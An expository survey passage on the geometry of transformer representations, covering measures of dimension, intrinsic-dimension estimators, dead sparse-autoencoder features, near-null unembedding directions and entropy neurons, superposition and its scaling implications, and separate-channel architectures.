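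Other layers use much more of their rank. On a second set of questions, a smaller model called MiniLM scored 55.58 after the researchers shortened its last three layers, but only 5.94 after they did the same to the three layers before those. The choice of channels also matters. In the middle layers of RoBERTa-base, ranking channels by singular value alone gave a score of 20.73 on the same questions. Including the variation in the ranking gave 59.77, with about ten fewer channels per head.

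The ranking gives a score of zero to any channel whose query-side dot product is the same for every token, even if the key side varies. Such a channel still affects attention, because it makes every token attend more to the same positions. A head that always attends to the first token of a text could work this way.

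## How many dimensions the activations occupy

A component's weights determine which directions it can write along. The number it uses also depends on the text, so researchers run the model, collect the activations at one point in the network, subtract their mean, and examine the singular values of the resulting matrix.

The exact rank of this matrix is rarely useful, because noise, rounding and rare inputs push activations slightly off any lower-dimensional subspace. Points that lie exactly on a line have rank 1 after centring, but moving one of them off the line by a thousandth raises the rank to 2. A large sample of real activations therefore has full or nearly full rank.

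### Graded counts of dimension

A graded count of dimensions barely changes when a tiny singular value is added. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about the participation ratio, a measure popular in neuroscience. If ten directions have equal variance and an eleventh has a thousandth as much, the rank is 11 but the participation ratio is 10.002.

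Four measures of dimension are common. Let σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … be the singular values of the centred activations, so that the variance along component i is proportional to σᵢ².

- The effective rank is exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσ is each singular value's share of their sum. The expression in brackets is the entropy of the shares.
- The participation ratio is (Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴.
- The stable rank is Σσᵢ² / σ₁², the total variance divided by the largest.
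- The variance-threshold count is the smallest number of leading components that together hold a chosen share of the variance, such as 95 per cent.

If n singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the first three measures all give n. They differ when the singular values are uneven, as with 4, 2, 1 and 1. These values' shares of their sum are ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛, whose entropy is 1.75 log 2, and the variances are in the ratio 16:4:1:1.

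| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | four nonzero values | 4 |
| Effective rank | 2^1.75 | 3.36 |
| Components for 95% of variance | (16 + 4 + 1) / 22 = 95.5% | 3 |
| Participation ratio | 22² / (16² + 4² + 1² + 1²) | 1.77 |
| Stable rank | 22 / 16 | 1.38 |

The effective rank is the highest of the graded measures because it uses the singular values without squaring them. Squaring gives more weight to the strongest direction, which has half of the sum of the singular values but 73 per cent of the variance. The threshold count is two for a threshold of 90 per cent of the variance, but a threshold of 99 per cent requires all four components.

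Papers do not use these names consistently. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) computes an "effective rank" from squared singular values, which would give 2.28 in this example. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) uses the same term for a variance-threshold count, and *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) uses it for the participation ratio of a weight matrix. From here on, effective rank means the version defined above, which Roy and Vetterli introduced in 2007.

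In a wide residual stream, estimates of dimension can differ a thousandfold depending on the measure. Suppose one of 4,096 singular values is 100 and the rest are 1. The effective rank is about 3,760, or 92 per cent of the full dimension, but the participation ratio is only about 2 because the strongest direction holds 71 per cent of the variance. A reported dimension therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which measure was used.

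Two published results show the same contrast. The next study below found that the residual stream's effective rank is about 90 per cent of its full dimension. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) reports that 30 principal components account for 40 to 90 per cent of the stream's variability in six models with widths of around 5,000. This second study also used different data, because it pooled all layers and scaled every activation to length 1, but the two results would be compatible even on the same data.

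It is just as easy to read too much into a low figure. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* examines how small changes to the stream in an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B affect its final state. The matrix describing this effect has an effective rank of 6.7 by the squared definition, and the paper concludes that only about seven of 4,096 directions survive. But in the example with one singular value of 100, the squared definition gives about 20, even though the other 4,095 directions still get through at a hundredth of the strength. A figure of 6.7 therefore shows that a few directions are amplified far more than the rest, but not that the rest are lost.

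### Errors from small samples and noise

Too few inputs make the participation ratio too low. If an analyst records every coordinate but only P inputs, Chun and colleagues' approximation becomes

1 / PR(measured) ≈ 1 / P + 1 / PR(true).

If the true value is 200, the estimate is about 100 from 200 inputs and about 167 from 1,000. The approximation assumes centred data in which all activations have similar lengths. Chun and colleagues derive an estimator that largely removes the bias by leaving out the terms in which an input is paired with itself.

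Noise has the opposite effect. If ten directions out of 1,000 have variance 1 and the others have none, the participation ratio is 10. Adding noise with variance 0.01 in every direction raises it to 39, because the noise in the 990 empty directions adds up. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes this problem for token representations averaged over many contexts. The noise left after averaging depends on how much a token's representation varies with context, and this variance differed by a factor of 700 between training runs. Noise can therefore make two models appear to differ in dimension. To correct for this, the paper splits the contexts into two halves and uses only the covariance between them, since independent noise in the two halves averages out.

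### Attention writes in fewer dimensions than MLPs

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, collected 10 million activations at each of several points in language models, enough to make the sampling error small. The summed output of all the attention heads in a layer had an effective rank of about 60 per cent of the width of the residual stream, compared with around 90 per cent for MLP outputs and the residual stream itself. The gap appeared across layers, datasets and four model families (GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3).

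Activations with an effective rank of 60 per cent can still vary along more than 60 per cent of directions. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, 74.7 per cent of the attention output's singular values were more than a hundredth of the largest, compared with 100 per cent for the MLP output and the residual stream.

The researchers also measured how many directions the model needs. They replaced the attention output with zero, which raised the loss, and then restored its components, starting with the strongest. Restoring 39.1 per cent of the dimensions, or about 1,600 of 4,096, recovered over 99 per cent of the lost performance. For the same recovery, the MLP output needed 95.3 per cent and the residual stream 96.9 per cent. The three percentages have different baselines, because removing the whole stream does far more damage than removing one layer's attention output. Attention needed far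 fewer dimensions even though its standard was stricter, since 1 per cent of its damage is a smaller absolute loss.

Head width alone does not explain the low effective rank, since a layer's heads together have enough output dimensions to fill the stream. To find the cause, Wang and colleagues separated the heads' averaged values, joined into one long vector z, from the matrix W_O that writes them to the stream. For a unit direction e in the stream, let v = W_Oᵀe. The variance of the attention output along e is then

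|v|² × (variance of z along the direction of v).

If z has variance 4 along that direction and |v| is ½, the output has variance 1 along e. In Llama's middle layer, variance in the strongest output directions mostly followed the variance of z. In the weakest directions, variance fell mainly because |v| was small, so W_O compresses the heads' outputs further. Wang and colleagues suggest, but did not separately test, that this happens because the heads' write subspaces overlap. Their explanation is plausible given how much the heads share directions.

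A component's own effective rank does not determine how it changes the effective rank of the stream. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) measured the stream before and after each sublayer in Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B on three question sets. At the layer it calls the bottleneck, attention raised the stream's effective rank by an average of 5.4 per cent, and the MLP lowered it by 6.6 per cent, the reverse of what their outputs alone might suggest. An addition along a single weak direction raises the effective rank by making the singular values more even, while an addition spread over many directions lowers it if it mostly strengthens the leading direction.

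### Why some learned features never activate

Sparse autoencoders, a common interpretability tool, may work less well on the low-rank output. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Many features are dead, meaning that they never activate. Wang and colleagues tested published autoencoders for every layer of Llama-3.1-8B over 10 million tokens and found that dead features were concentrated where the effective rank was low, in all the attention outputs and the last two MLP outputs.

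They attribute dead features to random starting directions, many of which point largely outside the part of the space that the activations use. They therefore projected the initial directions onto the strongest singular directions of the data. For an autoencoder with a million features on Llama's attention outputs, this change and a different optimiser reduced the share of dead features from 87 per cent to below 1 per cent. Both changes were needed, because many features still died at that size with the new starting directions alone. The paper calls low rank a "root cause" in one place, but its discussion describes a strong correlation whose mechanism is unresolved.

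Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, blame the mean of the activations instead. A feature with input weights w receives

w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ),

where μ is the mean. Only the second term depends on the input. Suppose one coordinate is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A feature with a weight of −0.01 on the large coordinate starts at −10, and ordinary variation almost never lifts it above zero. It never activates, so it gets no gradient with which to change its own weights. A feature with a weight of +0.01 activates on every input.

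The share of dead features depends on γ, the length of the mean divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. For random starting weights and 100,000 inputs, the researchers derive the share of features that can never exceed zero as Φ(−4.26/γ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This share is nearly zero at γ = 1, about 30 per cent at γ = 8, and approaches 50 per cent for very large means. More features die in autoencoders that keep only the k strongest features for each input, because the features best aligned with the mean are always among those k. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of features that never exceeded zero and 0.89 with the share that were never among the k strongest.

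Subtracting the mean directly tests this account. It reduced the share of features dead at the start from 83 per cent to nearly zero in the protein model ESM3, and from 98 to under 5 per cent in AlphaFold3. Autoencoders can learn the offset during training, but at γ of 30 or more, 75 to 90 per cent of features were still dead after 2 million steps.

The two accounts are compatible, and the second study contains evidence for both. In the genomic model Evo1, four of 4,096 principal components hold 99 per cent of the variance, and 73 per cent of features were dead at the start even after centring. Rescaling the activations to have equal variance in every direction prevented these deaths. Simon and colleagues recommend this rescaling when the effective rank of the covariance is below about 2 per cent of the width. That threshold can't be compared with the 60 per cent for attention outputs, because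 it is calculated from variances, which give a much lower effective rank than singular values do.

It is still unclear which cause matters more for attention outputs. Simon and colleagues studied the residual stream, where they could train autoencoders without dead features on every language model they tried. Wang and colleagues subtracted the mean before measuring effective rank, so their measure would not reveal a large offset. Training autoencoders on centred attention outputs, starting from ordinary random directions, would help separate the two causes.

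### Intrinsic dimension

All the measures so far count straight directions. Points on a circle need only one number each, the angle, but they span a plane. If they are spread evenly around the circle, the effective rank, participation ratio and stable rank are all 2. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe the points locally, which for the circle is 1. A curve that winds through all 768 dimensions of a stream also has an intrinsic dimension of 1, so data with a low intrinsic dimension may not fit in a low-dimensional subspace.

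The usual estimators rely on distances between neighbours. The two-nearest-neighbour method, which *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) sets out in detail, works as follows:

1. For each point, find the distances r₁ and r₂ to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours.
2. Compute the ratio m = r₂/r₁.
3. Sort the ratios, and for each one find the fraction F of ratios that are no larger.
4. Plot −log(1 − F) against log m and fit a straight line through the origin. Its slope is the estimated dimension.

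The distances from a point to its two nearest neighbours can be used to estimate dimension because the volume of a ball of radius r in d dimensions is proportional to rᵈ. If the points are spread evenly at this scale, the probability that the second neighbour is more than m times as far away as the first is m⁻ᵈ. The second neighbour is therefore more than twice as far away for half of the points on a curve, a quarter on a surface, and about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. A related method, GRIDE, is less sensitive to noise because it compares more distant neighbours, such as the 32nd and 64th.

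*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) applied GRIDE to the stream at the last token of 20-token passages, in five models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters and streams of width 4,096. The intrinsic dimension was in the tens at most layers. In four of the models, it rose to a peak that began around layer 6 or 7 of 32 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, the peak lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. Shuffling the words made the peak much smaller, and untrained models did not have one.

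From around the peak onward, small classifiers trained on the stream could recover syntactic and semantic properties of the text much better than in earlier layers. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the model first builds an abstract representation of the text and then narrows it towards a prediction.

Several later studies found the same shape. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) found a mid-depth peak with three estimators. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena* (2026) found one in every model it tested, and a second, late peak in OLMo, Pythia and Qwen. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peaks of about 19 to 22 dimensions in six smaller models with widths from 768 to 2,048, so the estimate barely grew with width.

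In *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, Cheng and Antonello (2024) compared layers by how well they predict the brain activity of three people listening to podcasts. Layers with a higher intrinsic dimension predicted it better, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.96 in four models. The number of principal components needed for 99 per cent of the variance correlated about as strongly with prediction. The participation ratio also correlated strongly in three OPT models, but its correlation in Pythia-6.9B was −0.05, so here too the finding could depend on how dimension is measured.

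### Do these estimates measure dimension?

The peak is easy to reproduce, but it may not be a peak in dimension. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) point out that nearly all network layers are Lipschitz, which means they can stretch distances by at most a fixed factor. Such a layer can bend or flatten a curve, but it can't turn the curve into a filled surface. The true intrinsic dimension therefore can't increase from one layer to the next, yet the estimates increase in the early layers of many networks. The estimators also underestimate high dimensions, by a margin that grows with the true dimension. A constant bias would still allow comparisons between layers, but Schulte and Rügamer's theorem, where it applies, rules out a constant bias.

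The theorem applies most directly to image networks, where each layer's output depends only on the previous layer's output. In a transformer, it covers the streams at all positions taken together. The stream at the last position also receives information from earlier positions through attention, so its own dimension can rise without contradicting the theorem. For example, if every text ends in the same word, the activations at the last position are a single point before the first layer and many different points after it. With a finite vocabulary and a fixed text length, there are only finitely many inputs, and a finite set of points strictly has dimension zero. For language models, the estimators measure how those points are arranged at the scale of the chosen neighbours.

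The ranking of nouns and prepositions by intrinsic dimension depends on the sample of words. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) reports a higher intrinsic dimension for nouns than for prepositions in nearly every layer of Qwen3-8B. But prepositions had the higher dimension in a sample of 25 different words of each kind, with 400 examples per word and matched frequencies.

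The number of examples per word explains much of this. The stream at a word usually lies closer to other occurrences of the same word than to different words. Suppose there are m examples of each word and the estimator uses neighbours out to the k-th. If k is below m, all the neighbours can be occurrences of the same word, and the estimate reflects how context changes that word. If k is well above m, it reflects how different words are arranged. Osman and colleagues used 10,000 examples and k = 128. Their unmatched sample had over 2,600 nouns, or about four examples of each, but only 43 prepositions, or about 230 of each. They were therefore comparing how different nouns are arranged with how context changes a single preposition.

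The researchers tested the rule with six values of k from 16 to 512. The curves nearly coincided when plotted against k/m, and the estimates changed where the rule predicted. Comparing layers on one set of texts reduces the problem of unequal samples but does not eliminate it, because occurrences of the same word become less tightly clustered in the last layers. A mid-depth peak is good evidence that training changes how the stream is organised at those layers, but the dimension estimated at the peak is much weaker evidence of how many independent properties the model represents there.

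### Directions that the unembedding barely reads

The unembedding responds to some directions of the residual stream much more weakly than to others. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) found that the unembedding of LLaMA 2 13B has one large singular value, whose direction tracks how common a token is, followed by a long tail that declines steeply only at the very end. The embedding matrix has a similar spectrum, but with more large values at the start. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) reports that the singular values of GPT-2 small's unembedding drop almost to zero around the 755th of 768.

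These weakest directions form a near-null space, whose size depends partly on where researchers set the cutoff. Stolfo and colleagues use the last 12 directions in GPT-2 small, where the drop is sharp. Cancedda uses the last 5 per cent, which is 256 directions in LLaMA 2 13B, and calls them "dark".

Cancedda found attention heads and MLP layers whose output weights favour the dark directions, which the unembedding barely reads. In LLaMA 2 13B, the MLP in layer 3 adds a very large and almost entirely dark vector at the first token, which serves as an attention sink. A head's attention weights must sum to 1 even when no token holds useful information for that head, so heads put the surplus on the first token. Copying the vector from there does little harm because it hardly affects the token scores.

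Cancedda tested this by removing dark signals from the stream. The loss rose sharply, even when they were removed only from the first token. Swapping the dark parts of later tokens between texts did not cause such a rise. When Cancedda kept the dark directions and removed a quarter of the others after layer 12, the loss rose only from 2.47 to 2.74.

Stolfo and colleagues found a different use for the near-null space. Some neurons in the last MLP layer have unusually large output weights that point almost entirely into it. Adding a large vector there increases the divisor in the final layer normalisation, which shrinks every token score. If two tokens have scores of 4 and 2, the first gets 88 per cent of the probability they share. Halving both scores reduces this to 73 per cent but leaves the order unchanged. Because these neurons change the entropy of the prediction, researchers call them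 entropy neurons.

To confirm that entropy neurons act through the divisor, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its mean, once with the divisor free to change and once with it fixed. Fixing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 random neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. They found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 2 7B. On repeated text, these neurons make the model less confident, which limits the loss when copying turns out to be wrong.

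Later work supports this mechanism and suggests it is stable. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found the same neurons in versions of GPT-2 without layer normalisation, where they can no longer affect confidence this way. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that base models and their post-trained versions have largely the same entropy neurons. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) identified some autoencoder features in the near-null space that strongly change the entropy of the output and others whose removal has almost no effect, so not everything in that space regulates confidence.

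The near-null space also helps models use their context. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) shuffled the dark parts of the stream among all positions of a text except the first, in layers 20 to 23. Some prompts contained a passage with a false fact, which the model should repeat when asked about the passage. Others asked a factual question without a passage. As a control, the researchers shuffled a subspace from the middle of the spectrum, chosen so that shuffling it did equal damage on ordinary text. The table gives the share of cases in which the model preferred the target answer.

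| Model and task | Unchanged | Middle directions shuffled | Dark directions shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, passage (NQ-Swap) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B, passage (ConflictQA) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B, no passage (Cities) | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, passage (NQ-Swap) | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no passage (Cities) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In Qwen, shuffling the dark directions mostly stopped the model from using the passage but left factual recall intact; the effect in Llama was much milder. Swapping dark parts between sequences of random tokens also reduced Qwen's accuracy at copying a repeated block by up to 95 per cent. Cancedda had concluded from the average loss on ordinary text that dark signals serve mainly as attention sinks. Kuleshova and colleagues also found little change in that average for most layers, so the average can hide a large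 effect on copying. Entropy neurons may contribute to this use of context. In *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), removing them switched a model between relying on its context and relying on its stored knowledge more often than removing random neurons did.

Even the direct effect of these directions on predictions is larger than their singular values suggest. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, shifted the final state of ten models by equal distances along the weakest 5 per cent of directions and along random directions. The shifts along the weak directions changed the token scores less, but on average changed the predicted probabilities several times as much. Xu kept the normalisation's divisor fixed, so entropy neurons can't explain the result.

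A singular value weights every token equally, but a prediction usually depends on a few likely tokens. If "cup" and "glass" are equally likely, raising the score of "cup" by 1 and lowering that of "glass" by 1 gives "cup" 88 per cent of their combined probability, although the sum of squared score changes is only 2. A random change that shifts each of 50,000 scores by about 0.1 gives a sum of 500, but it typically changes the gap between the scores of "cup" and "glass" by only 0.14. Xu found that an unusually large part of the difference between the two leading candidates lies along the weakest directions.

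Most of the extra loss came from a tenth of the documents. The weak directions changed the prediction more than random ones in 47 to 68 per cent of documents, depending on the model. The result still matters for compression, where deleting the directions with the smallest singular values is standard practice. In all ten models, deleting these directions from the unembedding raised the loss more than deleting the same number of random directions.

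## How a space holds more features than it has dimensions

At most d directions in a d-dimensional space can be mutually perpendicular. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so it can hold at most 768 features without overlap, yet the model's vocabulary alone has 50,257 tokens. If each feature has its own direction and there are more than d features, some of the directions must overlap. How much interference this causes depends on how many features are active at once and on how later layers read them.

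### Nearly orthogonal directions

The cosine between two random directions in a d-dimensional space is typically about 1/√d in magnitude, or 0.036 for d = 768. About 95 per cent of pairs are therefore within 4 degrees of a right angle.

A space has room for a great many such directions. The probability that two random unit vectors have a cosine above ε in absolute value is at most 2 exp(−dε²/2). N vectors form fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs above ε is less than N² exp(−dε²/2). If this is at most 1, some set of N vectors has no such pair. Solving for N gives

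N = exp(dε²/4).

With 768 dimensions and ε = 0.3, the formula guarantees about 32 million directions. Doubling the width squares the number, to about 10¹⁵. The number grows exponentially with d, but the guarantee is useful only if ε is not too small. For ε = 0.1, the formula guarantees just six directions in 768 dimensions, far fewer than the 768 in an orthogonal basis.

There is also a limit to how small the overlaps can be, known as the Welch bound. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, derives it as follows. Let W be a matrix with N unit vectors as its columns, so that the entries of WᵀW are their cosines. The squared singular values of W add up to N, and at most d of them are nonzero. The sum of the squared entries of WᵀW is therefore at least N²/d. The N entries on the diagonal are all 1, and the remaining N(N − 1) entries share what is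 left. Their average square is at least

(N − d) / (d(N − 1)),

and the largest cosine cannot be below the square root of this average. For 7,680 vectors in 768 dimensions, some pair must have a cosine of at least 0.034 in absolute value.

Random directions have a typical cosine of 0.036, which is already close to this limit. Arranging the directions carefully mainly reduces the largest cosines, which would reach about 0.2 among 7,680 random directions.

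### How much noise a reader picks up

Suppose the stream is a sum of feature directions wⱼ, each of length 1 and multiplied by the feature's strength fⱼ. A neuron that reads along wᵢ computes

wᵢ · x = fᵢ + Σ fⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the other features. The sum is interference. If 50 other features are active with strength 1 along random directions, each adds a term with variance 1/768, and the total has a standard deviation of √(50/768) ≈ 0.26.

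Whether noise of 0.26 is tolerable depends on how many features the model has to tell apart. Take 7,680 features and report one as present when its reading exceeds 0.5, halfway between absent and present. The normal distribution then gives these averages for one input:

| Active features | Noise | Active features missed | Inactive features reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 25 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 21 |
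| 50 | 0.26 | 1 | 190 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 8 | 630 |

With ten active features, the threshold almost always gives the right answer. With 50, false reports outnumber true ones by almost four to one, because even a small error rate produces many errors among the 7,630 inactive features. Superposition therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that few are active on any one input. A ReLU neuron can apply the threshold through a negative bias. The bias also lowers the readings of active features, but later weights can partly correct for that.

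These are averages over random combinations, and some combinations are much worse. If five active features each have a cosine of 0.2 with an inactive one, together they produce the same reading as that feature at full strength. For typical combinations, the noise stays constant if the width grows in proportion to k, the number of active features. Shi and colleagues cite a proof by Garg and colleagues that a single linear reader needs a width that grows nearly as fast as k² to be accurate for every combination. Compressed sensing methods, which search for the sparsest set of features that fits each activation, need a width roughly proportional to k, but a neuron computes only one weighted sum and cannot do this search.

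### The toy autoencoder

Until 2022, superposition was mostly a conjecture about why single neurons respond to unrelated concepts. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn it. Their networks compress a list x of feature values into a shorter vector h and then try to restore it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column i of W is the direction of feature i. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, with more weight on features the researchers designated as important.

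Shi and colleagues work through the simplest case, two features in one dimension, where each feature equals 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. If the features have opposite directions, the stored value is h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) the second, unless both are active, in which case h is 0 and both look absent. The expected squared error is 2p², compared with p for storing one feature perfectly and always guessing zero for the other, so sharing the dimension is better when p is below ½. At p = 0.01, the shared code accounts for 99 per cent of each feature's variance. Without the ReLU, the best linear readout accounts for only 50 per cent, however rare the features are.

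Elhage and colleagues trained a network with five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network represented only the two most important ones, each in its own dimension, much as PCA would. At 80 per cent sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a regular pentagon.

When five feature directions form a pentagon, the cosine is 0.31 between neighbouring directions and −0.81 between the others. If one feature is active with strength 1, the five readings are 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. The ReLU removes the negative readings without changing the correct one. A bias of −0.31 would remove the two small positive readings, but it would also lower the correct reading to 0.69. The trained network has a slight negative bias and somewhat longer vectors, which is a compromise between these two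 errors.

To measure how features share the space, Elhage and colleagues assign each one a fraction of a dimension,

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²,

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. In the pentagon this is 1/(1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655) = 2/5, and five features at 2/5 each use up the two dimensions. A feature in an opposite pair has ½ and one with a dimension to itself has 1. In a larger network with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the average stayed at ½ over a wide range of sparsity, so opposite pairs were the favoured arrangement there. The researchers suspected that such neat shapes were partly peculiar to the toy model, and later work supports this.

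### Computing with overlapping features

The autoencoder only has to store features, but the layers of a language model also have to compute new ones from them, which requires more width. The number of stored features can grow exponentially with the width m. Computation is more limited, according to a result by Adler and Shavit that Shi and colleagues review. A network of fixed depth and precision that can be set to compute any chosen list of pairwise combinations ("A and B") has at most about m²/log m outputs. A network for one particular list may need less width.

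Showing that a trained network computes in superposition is also hard. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which a network with 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. It had a lower loss than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, so it seemed to be computing on more features than it had neurons. A later study traced the advantage to a flaw in the task, in which a fixed random embedding mixed the features together. When the researchers removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared.

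A third study removed the mixing and changed the loss instead. With squared error, the network again handled only half of the features. With the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, it handled all 100. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron handled 10 to 12 features. Small networks can therefore learn to compute in superposition, but whether they do depends on details of the loss.

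### When interference helps

Features in the toy autoencoder are mostly independent, but real ones often occur together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows that interference between correlated features can improve a reading. In an extreme case, two features always have the same strength f, and both are represented by the same vector of length 1/√2. Each reading then gets ½f from its own feature and ½f from the other, for a total of f. No ReLU is needed, and the two vectors have a total squared length of 1, instead of 2 for two unit vectors.

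To study realistic correlations, Prieto and colleagues trained the autoencoder on the presence or absence of 10,000 common words in passages from Wikipedia. With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings clustered instead of spreading out to minimise their overlap. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights, brought them back. Weight decay favours clustering because filtering out interference requires vectors of length about 1 for every feature, while correlated features that share directions can have shorter vectors.

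Clusters of related features also occur in language models, so this account fits real models better than regular polygons do. It implies that two features may have a high cosine because they occur together. The arrangement also depends on what later components read. In the small model of Franco and colleagues, adding an attention head made the features that the head used orthogonal to all the others.

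### Superposition and scaling laws

The loss of language models falls with model size, closely following a power law. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, attribute part of this decline to interference. They trained the toy autoencoder at many widths on up to 10,240 features, some much more frequent than others, and controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay.

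With positive weight decay, the networks represented only the most frequent features. Their loss matched the total frequency of the dropped features, so how quickly it fell with width depended on the frequency distribution. When the researchers instead pushed every vector towards length 1, the networks kept nearly all the features, and the loss came from overlaps between their vectors. The squared cosine between two vectors is typically about 1/d, and the loss was roughly proportional to 1/d for a wide range of frequency distributions. It fell faster when the frequencies were very uneven.

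Weight decay discourages superposition in this study but encourages a form of it in the Wikipedia experiment, probably because the data differ. Short vectors are enough to represent features that predict one another, but independent features need vectors of length near 1 or are not worth representing.

Liu and colleagues then fitted the losses of four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with a constant plus a term proportional to 1/d^α, where d is the model's width. They found α = 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted value of 1. At that value, doubling the width would remove about 47 per cent of the width-dependent part of the loss, compared with the predicted 50 per cent.

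The agreement is suggestive, but other explanations are possible. Wider models are usually deeper too, so the fit cannot isolate the effect of width. Liu and colleagues argue that the loss due to limited depth probably falls at a similar rate, but they did not test this. They treated tokens as the features and examined only the unembedding. The squared overlaps between its vectors were roughly proportional to 1/d, but this would also be true of random vectors. A stronger test would be to vary the interference at a fixed width and depth and measure whether the loss changes as predicted.

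### What overlap means for subspaces

If features are in superposition, no subspace belongs to a single feature. For example, subtracting the projection onto one feature's direction in the pentagon leaves the other four features on a single line. The deleted feature's two neighbours keep 90 per cent of their squared length, and the two features farther away keep 35 per cent. On each side of zero, one neighbour and one farther feature now point in the same direction, so the farther feature at full strength looks the same as the neighbour at a strength of 0.62.

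Deleting one direction does much less damage in 768 dimensions, where each of the other features loses about 1/768 of its squared length. But the deletion affects thousands of features, and the losses add up as more directions are deleted. Deleting a 64-dimensional subspace removes a twelfth of the average feature's squared length. Elhage and colleagues point out that superposition also prevents researchers from finding features one at a time by identifying a direction, removing it and searching what remains. Each removal would distort the features not yet found.

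Dimension is also a poor guide to the number of features. Activations from the pentagon spread evenly over two dimensions and have an effective rank of 2, although they encode five features. Conversely, five features that always occur together with the same strength take up only one dimension. PCA returns at most d directions in a d-dimensional space, so it cannot find a separate direction for each feature when there are more than d.

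Sparse autoencoders can return more than d directions, but the researcher chooses how many. Shi and colleagues mention one trained on Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million units, of which about 12 million ever activate. Neither number is a count of the model's features, since several units may share one feature. The developers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders, make the same point about its 30 million units.

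Overlap also makes weights harder to interpret. A neuron that reads one feature also has a small nonzero weight on every feature that overlaps with that feature, even if the connection serves no purpose. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls such weights "a central issue" for explaining a model's circuits in general. Explaining the model's behavior on a single input is easier because most of the overlapping features are inactive.

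### Architectures with separate channels

Developers can build a model whose parts write to separate places, instead of untangling a shared stream afterwards. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) does this in two ways. First, it splits the residual stream into a sum of two streams. Attention heads write only to a token stream, which starts as the token embedding, and MLP layers write only to a context stream, which starts at zero. Second, it divides each stream into one block of coordinates per head and restricts how information passes between blocks.

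In the strictest version, each head takes its values from its own block and writes back to the same block, so the heads' write subspaces are exactly orthogonal. A less strict version, called Kronecker mixing, lets a head's block receive a scaled copy of another head's whole block. With six heads, each mixing step is then a table of 36 numbers showing how much each head passes to each other head. These restrictions apply only to what heads move, since queries and keys can still read everything.

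Kerce and Fox trained models with under 30 million parameters on teaching materials for schoolchildren. The table shows the validation loss for different kinds of mixing.

| Mixing between heads | Loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 2.42 | – |
| Kronecker in attention | 2.48 | 2.5% |
| None in attention | 2.50 | 3.3% |
| None in attention or MLP | 2.62 | 7.9% |

These increases understate the total increase in loss, because all four models already had two streams. In a separate comparison with a larger vocabulary and shorter training, a model with one stream had a loss of 2.58 and a model with two had a loss of 2.67, about 3 per cent higher. Nobody has shown how either increase changes in large models.

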